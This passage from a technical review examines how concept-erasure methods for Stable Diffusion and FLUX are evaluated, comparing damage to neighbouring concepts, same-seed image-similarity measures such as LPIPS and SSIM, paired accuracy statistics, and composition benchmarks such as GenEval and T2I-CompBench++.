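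If the target is "cup", all 64 cup prompts belong to the erase set. The preserve set is everything else, which means 64 prompts for each of the other 78 objects. CLIP classified the images, and three vision-language models answered questions of the form "Is there a … in the image?" These are CLIP's accuracies in percent on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Model | Erase set (lower is better) | Preserve set (higher is better) |
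|---|---|---|
| Base model | 92.7 | 92.2 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 |

For each method, the preserve-set accuracies from all four judges lie within three points of each other. Saha and colleagues repeated the test for four of the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 and got almost the same numbers.

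Saha and colleagues measured a concept's distance from the target either by the cosine similarity between the two concepts' CLIP text vectors or by the number of words that have to change to turn one into the other. If the target is "blue car", for example, "blue bus" is one change away, "large bus" two and "large red bus" three. The count reflects shared wording, not likeness, so "blue handbag" is also one change away.

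By both measures, accuracy on the preserve set rose with distance from the target. When Saha and colleagues erased "cup", accuracy on "wine glass" fell from 91% to between 41% and 47%, depending on the method. Erasing "blue couch" with four of the methods left the model unable to generate a blue chair.

Accuracy on the erase set also rose with distance from the target, though it should be low everywhere. After the erasure of "bird", the models no longer drew a bird for the plain prompt but still drew one for "a red bird". The effect of these edits seems to fade with distance whether or not a concept should be erased, so they damage a nearby wine glass but leave a more distant red bird intact.

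Saha and colleagues found that erasing an object's variants one at a time removed the object more thoroughly than erasing them all together. But they judged this by accuracy on the target, and each extra edit could also further harm neighboring concepts.

### Attributes that end up on the wrong object

Erasure can also damage how a model renders the rest of a prompt that mentions the target. In one form of this damage, which Saha and colleagues call attribute leakage, the target's attribute appears on another object. They tested models with "couch" erased on prompts such as "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant" and checked whether the plant was blue. CLIP detected the target's attribute on the other object in 35.0% of images from the base model, compared with 52.1% (UCE) to 61.1% (SPM) from the erased models.

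Erasure changed the model's behavior most consistently for color, where the rate rose from 20% to between 46% and 50%. Saha and colleagues report that size leaks the most, and it has the highest rates after erasure, at 67% to 76%, but the base model's rate for size was already 55%, so the increase was much smaller than for color. Size is also hard to judge from a picture, because a "large donut" has no fixed size.

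Attention maps, which show which parts of the picture respond to each word of the prompt, offer a partial explanation. In one example, the base model's attention for "wooden" fell on a bench next to a bird. After "bench" was erased, that attention moved to the bird, and the model generated a wooden bird. The attribute still influences the picture through cross-attention, although the object it described is gone.

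This suggests that some leakage is a by-product of successful erasure. Successful erasure can't be the only cause, though, because RECE removed the target most often in this test but leaked less than SPM, which removed it least often. The test also lacks a control prompt in which the attribute belongs to an object other than the target. Without one, it can't show whether an erased model has become worse at assigning attributes in general or only fails when the target's name is in the prompt.

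### Why SEE and EMMA disagree

SEE found much more damage than the other benchmarks. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three methods lost in each one, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Method | EraseBench, similar objects | EMMA, similar objects | EMMA, random objects | SEE, all other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 2.3 | 8.5 | 1.0 | 25.3 |
| MACE | 18.6 | 15.1 | 2.8 | 36.7 |
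| ESD | 19.1 | 19.9 | 6.6 | 38.3 |

EraseBench and EMMA report roughly the same results for objects similar to the erased one, although they used different neighbors, prompts and judges. EraseBench, EMMA and SEE rank the methods in the same order. But SEE's preserve set consists mostly of distant objects, and UCE lost 25 points on it, compared with one point in EMMA.

The definition of the preserve set can't explain this. EMMA's random group is a sample of 15 from the same 78 objects, so its average should be close to the average over all of them. Even if UCE had damaged every object as badly as it damaged EMMA's similar ones, the loss would be 8.5 points, a third of what SEE found. The preserve set does contain some harder cases when the target has an attribute. If the target is "blue couch", the model should still be able to generate "red couch". But only 48 of about 5,040 preserved prompts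 would then mention a couch, so failing on all of them would add less than one point to the loss.

Prompt form is a more promising explanation, but SEE's results count against it. EMMA uses only bare names, while 63 of SEE's 64 prompts per object add attributes, so an edited model might draw "a giraffe" correctly but fail on "a small red wooden giraffe". However, when the target is a bare name such as "car", the preserved prompts the fewest word changes away are other bare names, such as "bus", because attributes add to the distance. Accuracy was lowest near the target, so SEE seems to have found the most damage on bare names, where EMMA found almost none.

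EMMA's classifier checks only the object, so a white bus passes when the prompt asked for a red one. Saha and colleagues count that bus as a failure in one of their examples. If their judges applied this rule throughout, SEE's accuracy would combine lost objects with lost colors, sizes and materials, and a larger drop would be natural. But the base model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, scored 92%. Under this rule, it would have had to get nearly every attribute right on thousands of strange combinations, which is a lot to expect from a 2022 model.

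Judges can also fail specifically on images from edited models, as Wei and colleagues found with EMMA's object classifier. On images from models edited with UCE, the overlap with hand labels was 0.65 for EMMA's classifier, 0.52 for CLIP and 0.36 for ShareGPT4V, a vision-language model. SEE relies on CLIP and on vision-language models, so it may undercount objects that are present. But SEE's four judges agreed within three points, while CLIP and ShareGPT4V disagreed widely on the UCE images, which came from prompts for the erased object. Four different models would probably not agree so closely if their errors were that large.

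Another possible cause is the choice of images. Saha and colleagues report 20,224 images for each model. Running every prompt on a separate erased model for each of the 79 objects would take about 1.6 million images per method, or 46 days on one graphics card at the 2.5 seconds per image that Wei and colleagues measured for Stable Diffusion 1.4. If 20,224 is instead the total for all of a method's targets, each target got about 256 images, and the average would depend on which prompts they chose. A selection weighted towards close neighbors would produce a much larger loss than a random one.

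Some of SEE's other results are also hard to reconcile with such widespread damage. After UCE erased "vehicle", 94.2% of the images from prompts for cars, buses and other vehicles still contained a vehicle, compared with 95.7% for the base model. This test is lenient because a bus counts as correct for a car prompt. Still, it would be odd if erasing "vehicle" hardly affected cars while erasing a single object lowered scores by 25 points across 78 others. SEE's limitations section also describes the study as covering only closed-form methods, although its tables include ESD and AdvUnlearn, which train the model.

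Studies other than SEE suggest that UCE has little effect on objects distant from the erased concept. UCE lost almost no accuracy in the CIFAR-10 test by Lu and colleagues, and every method in EraseBench preserved the house and hot air balloon. SEE's ranking of methods and its finding that damage decreases with distance agree with the other studies and seem reliable. The absolute size of the losses it reports doesn't seem reliable until someone reproduces it.

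A fairly small experiment could settle much of the disagreement. Someone could prompt one of SEE's erased models with the bare names of the 78 other objects, then again with attributes added. Scoring the object separately from its color, size and material would show whether the model could no longer draw a bus or could still draw one but not make it red.

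## Comparing the two models' images from the same seed

Tests of neighboring concepts usually score the base model and the erased model separately, then compare their average scores. In a same-seed comparison, both models generate an image from the same prompt and starting noise, and the evaluator measures how much each pair of images differs. This method works for any prompt and needs no photographs or classifier.

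### What has to stay the same

The same prompt, seed, weights and settings always give the same picture, so if everything except the edit matches, any difference between the two models' pictures comes from the edit. Both runs need the same prompt text, image size, guidance strength, number of denoising steps and sampler (the procedure that removes the predicted noise at each step). If the erased model ran with more denoising steps than the base model, for example, the comparison would mix the effect of the extra steps with the effect of the erasure. Some samplers add fresh noise as they go, and that noise has to match too. The hardware and numerical precision also need to match, because the same seed can produce different noise on a CPU and a GPU, and lower precision changes the picture slightly.

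In *I-CARE*, Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026) report a mistake in how they handled seeds in their own demonstration. Their method erases each concept in turn, then generates images of all the concepts with each erased model. In their examples, erasing George W. Bush damaged the picture of Tony Blair but not the one of Arnold Schwarzenegger, and erasing the Griffon Bruxellois dog breed damaged the Affenpinscher but not the Australian Cattle Dog. They picked these pairs as illustrations, so the pairs don't show how often such damage happens.

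### Measures of how far a picture has moved

People can compare the pairs directly, as in the EraseBench study, but most papers use a formula. The oldest is PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which depends only on the average squared difference between pixel values, MSE:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

SSIM (structural similarity) compares small windows of the two images. For windows with means $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$, and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, it is

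$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The image's score is the average over all windows.

LPIPS passes both images through a recognition network and compares the features $F^l$ at several layers $l$:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x_0) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\|w_l \odot \left(F^l_{hw}(x) - F^l_{hw}(x_0)\right)\right\|^2$$

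Here $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the layer's grid, and the weights $w_l$ are learned from people's judgments of which images look alike. CLIP and DINOv2 similarity reduce each image to a single vector and take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

| Measure | Score for identical images | Mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | infinite | exact pixel values |
| SSIM | 1 | edges, contrast and layout |
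| LPIPS | 0 | local shapes and textures, and where they are |
| DINOv2 similarity | 1 | objects and overall appearance |
| CLIP similarity | 1 | subject matter |

Suppose a picture shows wallpaper with narrow black and white stripes, and the edited model shifts the pattern sideways by one stripe. Every pixel switches between black and white, so PSNR is 0 dB and SSIM is close to −1, its worst value. A person would see the same wallpaper, and CLIP similarity would probably stay near 1.

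Real images show a milder version of this gap. *Omni IIE Bench* (2026) tests models that edit images from instructions. After several rounds of edits, Qwen-image-edit's output had a CLIP similarity of 0.877 to the reference images, but an SSIM of 0.391 and a PSNR of 13.5 dB, which corresponds to a typical error of about 54 levels on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The choice of measure can therefore decide the result. While developing EMMA, Wei and colleagues tried DreamSim, a measure meant to match human perception, and dropped it because it disagreed with SSIM and CLIP, though the disagreement alone doesn't show which of the three was wrong.

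### LPIPS on erased and unrelated artists

In the ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues erased ten artists' styles one at a time and computed LPIPS between the base and edited models' images. LPIPS averaged about 0.38 for the erased artist (range 0.31 to 0.47) and 0.21 for unrelated artists (range 0.15 to 0.26). By this measure, images in the unrelated styles changed more than half as much as images in the erased style.

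Their user study suggests that most of this movement did little harm. Participants rated how likely a picture was to be by a given artist on a scale of 1 to 5. The base model's imitations averaged 3.21 (±0.15), compared with 2.92 (±0.18) after ESD-x had erased a different artist. The loss is probably real but small.

UCE changed unrelated styles much less. Gong and colleagues, *DuMo* (2025) and Shi and colleagues all report LPIPS in this form, and the figures for the same method and artist agree:

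| Erased artist | Method | LPIPS, erased artist | LPIPS, other artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | ESD-x | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Van Gogh | UCE | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Kelly McKernan | ESD-x | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Kelly McKernan | UCE | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Rembrandt | ESD-x | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Rembrandt | UCE | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The agreement may mean that later papers copied earlier numbers, or that shared prompts and seeds make the test easy to repeat. The papers describe the test less consistently. Shi and colleagues write in their appendix that the first LPIPS measures the distance to the artist's real work, but their ESD-x figures match those of Gong and colleagues, who compared with the base model's images.

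Gandikota and colleagues also used LPIPS to compare images generated from COCO captions before and after erasing nudity. UCE changed the images least, at 0.12, followed by ESD-x at 0.18 and ESD-u at 0.23. FID against photographs gave the opposite order, with UCE worst at 14.84 and ESD-u best at 14.16. The base model scored 14.49, so by FID, ESD-u improved the model even though it changed the images most.

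*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) still uses LPIPS to compare images from edited models with those from Stable Diffusion 1.4, generated from the same COCO prompts and seeds.

### Masking the target before measuring

When a prompt includes both the target and something else, a successful erasure has to change part of the image. Plain LPIPS counts that change as damage, so Shi and colleagues measure only the rest of the image. Their prompts name two celebrities, such as Bill Clinton, who is the target, and another person the model should still be able to depict.

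A face detector first finds the target in the base model's picture and draws a box around the face. Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects, turns the box into a precise mask. The evaluator then blacks out the masked area in both pictures and computes LPIPS:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}_u = \mathrm{LPIPS}(x \odot \bar M,\ \tilde x \odot \bar M)$$

Here $x$ is the base model's image, $\tilde x$ is the erased model's, and $\bar M$ is 0 on the target's face and 1 elsewhere.

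The mask covers only the face, so the measure still penalizes a method that replaces Clinton's hair, body and suit along with his features. Masking also lowers the score, because LPIPS averages over the whole image and the blacked-out areas are identical. If a face fills 30% of the picture and the rest has an LPIPS of 0.30, the score is about 0.21. All methods share the same masks, so their scores for the same celebrity are still comparable. Scores for different celebrities are harder to compare, since some may appear in closer portraits.

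By this measure, Shi and colleagues' method changed the surroundings less than Safe Latent Diffusion did. On two of the three celebrities, it also changed them less than GLoCE did, which confines its edit to the region where the target appears. Using only the first of the three stages in Shi and colleagues' method gave the best masked LPIPS but left more of the target's identity in the image.

Masked LPIPS can't show whether the other person is still recognizable, so Shi and colleagues also ran a celebrity detector. With Clinton erased, the detector recognized the other person in 96.7% of the pictures from their method, 58.7% from UCE and 14.7% from ESD-u.

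### SSIM with a separate test of the other content

*Mosaic* uses the same two-part approach on FLUX.1-dev with prompts that contain two or three targets. It measures SSIM against the base model's picture, without a mask. Separately, a language model lists everything else the prompt asks for, such as a bench, a hat or a snowy forest, and a vision-language model marks each item as present or absent. The share present is the selective alignment score. The list leaves out actions and facial expressions, so a character who should be jumping and now stands still loses no points. These are the results for prompts with two targets:

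| Targets in the prompt | Method | Targets removed | Other content present | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two characters | MACE | 29.2% | 81.2% | 0.375 |
| Two characters | EraseAnything | 4.0% | 93.4% | 0.379 |
| Two characters | Mosaic | 55.2% | 92.5% | 0.371 |
| Character and object | MACE | 20.9% | 81.6% | 0.392 |
| Character and object | EraseAnything | 2.9% | 93.3% | 0.380 |
| Character and object | Mosaic | 34.2% | 92.1% | 0.390 |

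SSIM barely separates the methods. Across all seven combinations of targets in the benchmark, it stayed between 0.35 and 0.41, while selective alignment ranged from 0.70 to 0.93. On prompts with a character and an object, SSIM ranks MACE first, although MACE lost far more of the other content than the competing methods did.

EraseAnything removed hardly any targets, so its pictures still showed nearly everything the prompt asked for. Yet its SSIM was only slightly higher than the other methods' on prompts with two characters, and lower than theirs on prompts with a character and an object. Perhaps its edit moved most pictures to a new layout, and an SSIM of 0.38 may be roughly what any two FLUX pictures of the same prompt score. Comparing the base model's pictures of the same prompt across different seeds would settle this, but *Mosaic* doesn't report that comparison. It also gives no selective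 alignment score for the base model, so it's unclear how much of the missing content the edits caused.

### A different picture isn't necessarily a worse one

*DuMo* treats a change of layout as a fault in itself. It finds that ESD's images for Van Gogh prompts differ greatly in structure from the original model's, and concludes that ESD erases too much. This inference is doubtful because of how diffusion models work.

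Guidance multiplies small changes. Suppose an edit shifts the network's prediction for the prompt by $\delta_c$ and its prediction for the empty prompt by $\delta_\varnothing$. The guided prediction then shifts by

$$\alpha\,\delta_c - (\alpha - 1)\,\delta_\varnothing$$

With a guidance strength $\alpha$ of 7.5 and an unchanged empty-prompt prediction, the guided prediction shifts by 7.5 times $\delta_c$. The next step then starts from a slightly different picture, which changes its prediction again. In the early steps, when the picture is mostly noise, a small change can determine whether a dog faces left or right. The two models' dogs may be equally good, but LPIPS, SSIM and PSNR will all show a large difference between the images.

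The table by Shi and colleagues can be used to check whether LPIPS tracks the loss of a style. Besides LPIPS, it gives the share of pictures in other artists' styles that GPT-5 still attributed to the right artist. After ESD-x erased Van Gogh, LPIPS on other artists was 0.26, among the highest of the ten methods, but accuracy was 98%, slightly above the base model's 95%. After RECE erased Kelly McKernan, LPIPS was only 0.04, but accuracy fell from 83% to 76%. Across the ten methods, the correlation between LPIPS and accuracy is about −0.4 when the target is Van Gogh and about 0 when it is McKernan. If LPIPS tracked the loss of a style closely, both correlations should be strongly negative, though ten methods are too few to measure a correlation well and GPT-5 makes mistakes.

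The UCE paper shows the same thing on a larger scale. Gandikota and colleagues erased growing numbers of artists and tested the model on COCO captions:

| Artists erased | LPIPS | CLIP score (base model 31.32) | FID (base model 14.49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 31.35 | 14.37 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 31.48 | 15.56 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 31.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 0.44 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
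| 1,000 | 0.47 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

With up to 50 artists erased, the images moved steadily away from the original model's while the other scores hardly changed. When the model then collapsed, LPIPS rose only from 0.30 to 0.44. Between 500 and 1,000 artists, the CLIP score fell another four points and LPIPS rose only 0.03, to 0.47. ESD-x also scored 0.47 on prompts for Rembrandt after his style was erased, where a large change was the goal. The two tests use different prompts, so the match is only rough, but an LPIPS of 0.47 clearly can't be used to tell whether a model is ruined.

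The opposite error is also possible, because a picture can stay almost the same and still lack something the user asked for. Suppose a prompt asks for a wine glass on a dinner table, the glass fills 2% of the picture, and the erased model leaves it out. If LPIPS is 0.6 where the glass was and 0 elsewhere, the average for the picture is 0.012, well below the 0.05 that UCE scored after erasing one artist. If removing the glass changes those pixels by 100 levels, the MSE is 200 and PSNR is about 25. Brightening the whole picture by 14 levels would give about the same PSNR, but the picture would still follow the prompt.

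### A noise floor from harmless changes

An LPIPS of 0.20 would be easier to interpret if evaluators could compare it with the LPIPS from changes that shouldn't damage the model. They could keep the weights and add a single denoising step, or change the same weights by the same total amount as the edit but in a random direction. The closest imitation of a real erasure is to run the method on a made-up word, so that it does everything except remove something the model knows. None of these changes is certain to be harmless, so evaluators should also check each altered model's accuracy.

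The top of the scale would come from comparing the base model's pictures of the same prompt from two different seeds. In a made-up example, harmless changes score 0.10 and different seeds score 0.60. An edit that scores 0.25 is then 30% of the way from the first score to the second. An edit that reached 100% would have broken the link between seed and picture, but the pictures could still be good.

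None of the studies described here reports such a floor. The closest figure for LPIPS is probably the 0.05 that UCE scored after erasing one artist with 999 others on its list of concepts to preserve, since neither FID nor the CLIP score got worse.

*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) chooses a weight change $\Delta W$ for which $\Delta W c_j = 0$ for every protected concept vector $c_j$. In theory, those concepts shouldn't shift, but in practice they do. The paper attributes this to the model using $c_j + q_j$, where $q_j$ encodes the word's position in the prompt, so the output shifts by $\Delta W q_j$. The text encoder also mixes information between words, which moves the vectors further from the protected ones.

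On Stable Diffusion 1.4, accuracy on the nine other object classes fell by an average of 2.4 points with this method and 19.5 with ESD. After three of the ten erasures with this method, accuracy rose by up to 1.2 points. Those gains are probably chance, so they give a rough idea of how much accuracy can vary when erasure doesn't harm the other classes.

### Counting lost and gained prompts

A same-seed design may be most useful for making accuracy tests more precise. Suppose an evaluator runs 200 prompts through both models, with one seed per prompt. The base model gets 180 right and the erased model gets 172, so accuracy falls by 4 points, from 90% to 86%.

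If the evaluator treats the two sets of images as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points.

The fall is then only about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. But the images come in pairs, so the evaluator can also count which prompts changed. Say the erased model lost 12 that the base model had right and gained 4 that it had wrong. The other 184 had the same result both times and say nothing about the difference. The paired formula from the tests of neighboring concepts now gives a standard error of

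$$\frac{1}{200}\sqrt{12 + 4 - \frac{(12-4)^2}{200}} \approx 0.020$$

and the same fall is about 2.0 standard errors. With so few changed prompts, an exact calculation is safer. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would happen about 7.7% of the time. That is suggestive evidence of damage, and a larger test could confirm it.

Pairing helps only if the two models' results on the same seed are correlated. If the edit changed the images so much that the results were independent, the evaluator would expect about 25 losses and 17 gains, and the drop would again be about 1.2 standard errors. Using several seeds per prompt can also make the standard error too small if each image is counted as independent, because four images of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. The evaluator should then calculate the standard error with each prompt as one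 unit.

The paired count also gives the evaluator 12 specific failures to look at. If the target was "cat" and nine of the failures are big cats, the damage is concentrated in concepts close to the target, which the 4-point average drop would not show. The four gains are probably prompts that the base model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, since erasure is unlikely to have taught the model anything. A few of the losses probably have the same cause. Running the harmless changes on the same 200 prompts would show how many results flip for that reason alone.

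## Composition and prompt-following tests

The tests described so far mostly use prompts for one thing at a time, such as a tiger or a portrait in Monet's style. Users often want several things in one picture, as in "a green bench and a red car", and say how they relate. After an erasure, a model might still draw benches and cars but fail to draw both together. The benchmarks GenEval and T2I-CompBench++ test this ability. Researchers built them to compare image generators, and erasure studies have recently started using them on edited models.

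### How GenEval scores an image

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) builds 553 prompts from templates filled with COCO's 80 object names, 11 basic colors, the numbers two to four, and four positions (above, below, left and right). The last column gives the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images that were correct in the paper's test.

| Task | Prompts | What the prompt requests | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
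|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | one object | 0.98 |
| Two objects | 99 | two different objects | 0.36 |
| Counting | 80 | two to four of one object | 0.35 |
| Colors | 94 | one object in a given color | 0.73 |
| Position | 100 | two objects, one placed relative to the other | 0.01 |
| Attribute binding | 100 | two objects, each in its own color | 0.07 |

The model generates four images for each prompt. Mask2Former, an object detector trained on COCO photographs, then finds and outlines the objects in each image. For position prompts, the evaluator compares the centers of the two objects and requires a minimum distance between them. For color prompts, it cuts out the object, replaces the background with gray, and has CLIP choose among the 11 colors. An image scores 1 if everything is right and 0 otherwise. A task's score is the share of correct images, and the overall score is the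 average of the six task scores.

Ghosh and colleagues compared GenEval's verdicts with people's judgments of 1,200 images. GenEval agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, close to the 88% agreement between two annotators. The images came from two unedited models and a collection of web images, so the detector's accuracy on images from erased models is unknown. In the EMMA benchmark, the object classifier did much worse on edited models' images.

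A GenEval score of 0.36 on two objects means that both objects appeared in 36% of the images. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.42 overall, which is very low by current standards. *RAISE* (2026), a method that refines an image step by step with the help of a vision-language model, scored 0.94 overall and 1.00 on two objects.

### How T2I-CompBench++ scores an image

*T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) covers eight kinds of prompt, with 300 test prompts for each. Different models judge the images for different kinds of prompt. The table shows each judge, the score of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Kendall's tau, which measures how well the judge's ranking of images matches people's ranking (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation).

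| Category | Judge | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | BLIP, a question-answering model | 0.377 | 0.63 |
| Shape | BLIP | 0.358 | 0.27 |
| Texture | BLIP | 0.416 | 0.52 |
| 2D spatial ("on the left of") | UniDet, an object detector | 0.125 | 0.48 |
| 3D spatial ("behind") | UniDet and a depth estimator | 0.303 | 0.31 |
| Numeracy | UniDet | 0.446 | 0.43 |
| Non-spatial ("talking to") | CLIP score | 0.308 | 0.25 |
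| Complex | average of BLIP, UniDet and CLIP | 0.308 | 0.28 |

For "a green bench and a red car", the evaluator gives BLIP two separate questions and multiplies the probabilities of a yes:

$$s = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{"a green bench?"}) \times P(\text{yes} \mid \text{"a red car?"})$$

Asking about each object separately stops BLIP from accepting a red bench and a green car when the prompt asks for a green bench and a red car. The image's score is the product of BLIP's probabilities for the two questions. If both were 0.6, the image would score 0.36, about the same as Stable Diffusion 1.4's average. An average of 0.36 therefore doesn't mean that 36% of the images were right.

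For left and right, the centers of the two objects must lie further apart horizontally than vertically, and the objects may overlap only slightly. For numeracy, each of the $n$ kinds of object in the prompt adds $1/(2n)$ to the score if it appears and another $1/(2n)$ if it appears in the right number. A picture with one pear and one knife scores 0.75 on "one pear and three knives".

The non-spatial score is an ordinary CLIP similarity, so it has a narrow range and measures relations poorly. Averaging all eight categories mixes different scales, so the mean is useful only for comparing models. EraseDiff, which destroyed the model in the test described next, still scored 0.197 on non-spatial prompts, and that category accounted for nearly half of its mean of 0.052.

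### Similar FID, different composition scores

Komaei Koma and colleagues ran both benchmarks on models with nudity erased. They tested 17 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, counting two variants of ResAlign separately, and left out any benchmark prompt that named the target. They also computed FID on 10,000 COCO images and ran GenEval on 12 of the methods, without its attribute-binding task. These are the results for those 12, ordered by FID:

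| Model | FID | T2I-CompBench++ mean | 2D spatial | GenEval, single object | GenEval, two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.87 | 0.321 | 0.117 | 0.925 | 0.351 |
| EAP | 17.46 | 0.299 | 0.070 | 0.906 | 0.263 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 17.71 | 0.310 | 0.113 | 0.928 | 0.273 |
| ESD | 17.96 | 0.287 | 0.086 | 0.903 | 0.240 |
| SPM | 18.04 | 0.322 | 0.125 | 0.947 | 0.323 |
| Receler | 18.18 | 0.299 | 0.090 | 0.944 | 0.258 |
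| UCE | 18.24 | 0.324 | 0.092 | 0.928 | 0.268 |
| ACE | 18.34 | 0.321 | 0.080 | 0.938 | 0.343 |
| AdvUnlearn | 18.48 | 0.203 | 0.052 | 0.931 | 0.199 |
| MACE | 18.82 | 0.267 | 0.056 | 0.897 | 0.242 |
| SalUn | 22.97 | 0.166 | 0.028 | 0.328 | 0.035 |
| Scissorhands | 49.49 | 0.118 | 0.002 | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| EraseDiff | 73.11 | 0.052 | 0.000 | 0.056 | 0.003 |

EraseDiff and Scissorhands collapsed on every test, and this was clear from their FID. SalUn's FID of 22.97 was also some warning. The other 14 methods, including five that aren't in the table, all had an FID between 17.46 and 19.10, close to the base model's 17.87, but their T2I-CompBench++ means ranged from 0.203 to 0.324.

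FID was a poor indicator of how well the models followed compositional prompts. AdvUnlearn and the milder ResAlign variant had nearly identical FIDs (18.48 and 18.49), but their mean T2I-CompBench++ scores were 37% and 3% below the base model's, respectively. EAP had the best FID of all 17, better than the base model's, but its score on 2D spatial prompts fell 40%.

FID was somewhat informative within the group of 14. By the published figures, its correlation with the T2I-CompBench++ mean is about −0.36, where −1 would be perfect because a lower FID is better. Komaei Koma and colleagues also computed CLIP scores on harmless prompts from Six-CD, another erasure benchmark. These correlate with the mean at about 0.85, or 0.58 without AdvUnlearn, which was an outlier on both measures. The CLIP score is crude, but it compares each image with its prompt, and it tracked the mean better than FID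 did here.

A more likely reason for these results than dilution alone is that FID doesn't use the prompts. If a caption mentions a dog on a bench and the model draws only the bench, the picture can still look like a COCO photograph. Dilution makes FID insensitive to the loss of one rare concept, but it can't fully explain the results because GenEval's objects are COCO's 80 categories, which appear often in COCO captions.

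### One object instead of two

On GenEval, all the erased models except the three that collapsed drew single objects about as well as the base model, scoring between 0.897 and 0.947. When asked for two objects, seven of the nine lost between 8 and 15 points. Each score is based on 396 images, so the standard error of a difference is about 3 points if the images are independent. ACE and SPM lost at most 3 points, which could be chance, but the other seven losses are probably real.

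Most tests of neighboring concepts, including EMMA's, prompt for one concept at a time, so they would miss a decline in a model's ability to draw two requested objects together. UCE had almost no effect on random objects in EMMA's test, but after it erased nudity, the model drew both requested objects in 26.8% of images, down from 35.1%.

AdvUnlearn's results show that the choice of prompts matters even between composition tests. Its color score fell by 52% on T2I-CompBench++ and 8% on GenEval, and its counting score fell by 50% and 8%, respectively. GenEval's color and counting prompts each name one kind of object, while T2I-CompBench++ puts two objects in every color prompt and several kinds in most counting prompts. Komaei Koma and colleagues noticed that AdvUnlearn often left out the first object in a prompt, which would produce this difference.

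Missing objects may also explain many of the lower spatial scores. If the base model drew both objects in 35% of the images for GenEval's position prompts, as it did for the two-object prompts, placing them at random in one of the four directions would make about 9% of the images correct. It scored 3.3%, partly because objects too close together don't count as placed. The base model therefore seems to have no real skill at placement to lose, and a drop after erasure may only mean that one of the objects is missing. ACE doesn't fit this explanation, since it kept its two-object score but still lost 31% on 2D spatial prompts.

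### Small counts and scores that rise

GenEval's position task has only 400 images, so a difference of a few correct images produces a large percentage change. The base model's score of 0.033 corresponds to 13 correct images. UCE, Receler, AdvUnlearn and SalUn are each listed with a fall of 38.5%, to 0.020, which corresponds to eight correct images, or five fewer than the base model. Every other percentage in that column also corresponds to a whole number of images out of 13.

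If a correct image were equally likely to come from either model, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 8 would happen about 38% of the time. Even MACE's fall from 13 correct images to four is borderline, since a split at least that uneven would happen about 5% of the time. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.01, or about four correct images, in the original test by Ghosh and colleagues. Against that baseline, MACE would have lost nothing and the other eight methods that didn't collapse would have improved.

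The two studies also report different scores for the base model on the easiest task. Ghosh and colleagues found that it drew single objects correctly 98% of the time, while Komaei Koma and colleagues found 92.5%. With 320 images per study, the gap is too large to be chance, so the settings probably differed. Scores from different GenEval runs are therefore no more comparable than FIDs from different papers, unless each study also tests the base model.

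T2I-CompBench++ scores are less noisy when evaluators follow its protocol of ten images per prompt, or 3,000 per category. *Infinity and Beyond* (2025), a comparison of newer generators, used one image per prompt. Komaei Koma and colleagues don't state how many images they used per prompt, and the number matters for a result like EAP's fall from 0.117 to 0.070. If the score behaves roughly like a share of correct images, the fall is about two standard errors with one image per prompt and about six with ten images.

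The evidence for an overall decline on 2D spatial prompts is stronger than the evidence for any one method's decline, because 16 of the 17 methods scored below the base model. Every method is compared with the same base score, so a base score that was unusually high by chance could produce this pattern by itself. But Huang and colleagues measured an even higher base score for the same category, 0.125.

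By contrast, 11 of the 17 erased models beat the base model on shape, with RECE improving by 18.5%. Removing nudity is unlikely to make a model better at drawing shapes, and Komaei Koma and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that coarse shape is robust. The base score of 0.326 may also have been low, since Huang and colleagues got 0.358 for the same model, and only four of the 17 erased models beat that. Shape is also the category where BLIP's scores agreed least with people's, so small gains there are weak evidence of improvement.

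This affects the averages too. UCE's mean of 0.324 is slightly above the base model's 0.321 only because a 16% gain on shape offset a 22% loss on 2D spatial prompts. The original base scores average 0.330, which no erased model reached. The safest conclusion is that SPM, UCE and ACE did little damage on average and none of them improved the model.

### Harmless prompts close to the target

T2I-CompBench++ prompts are unrelated to nudity, so they mostly measure damage to concepts far from the erased one. To test closer concepts, Komaei Koma and colleagues took 200 prompts that reliably produced nudity, had ChatGPT rewrite them without it ("a naked man" became "a man"), and scored the resulting images with BLIP.

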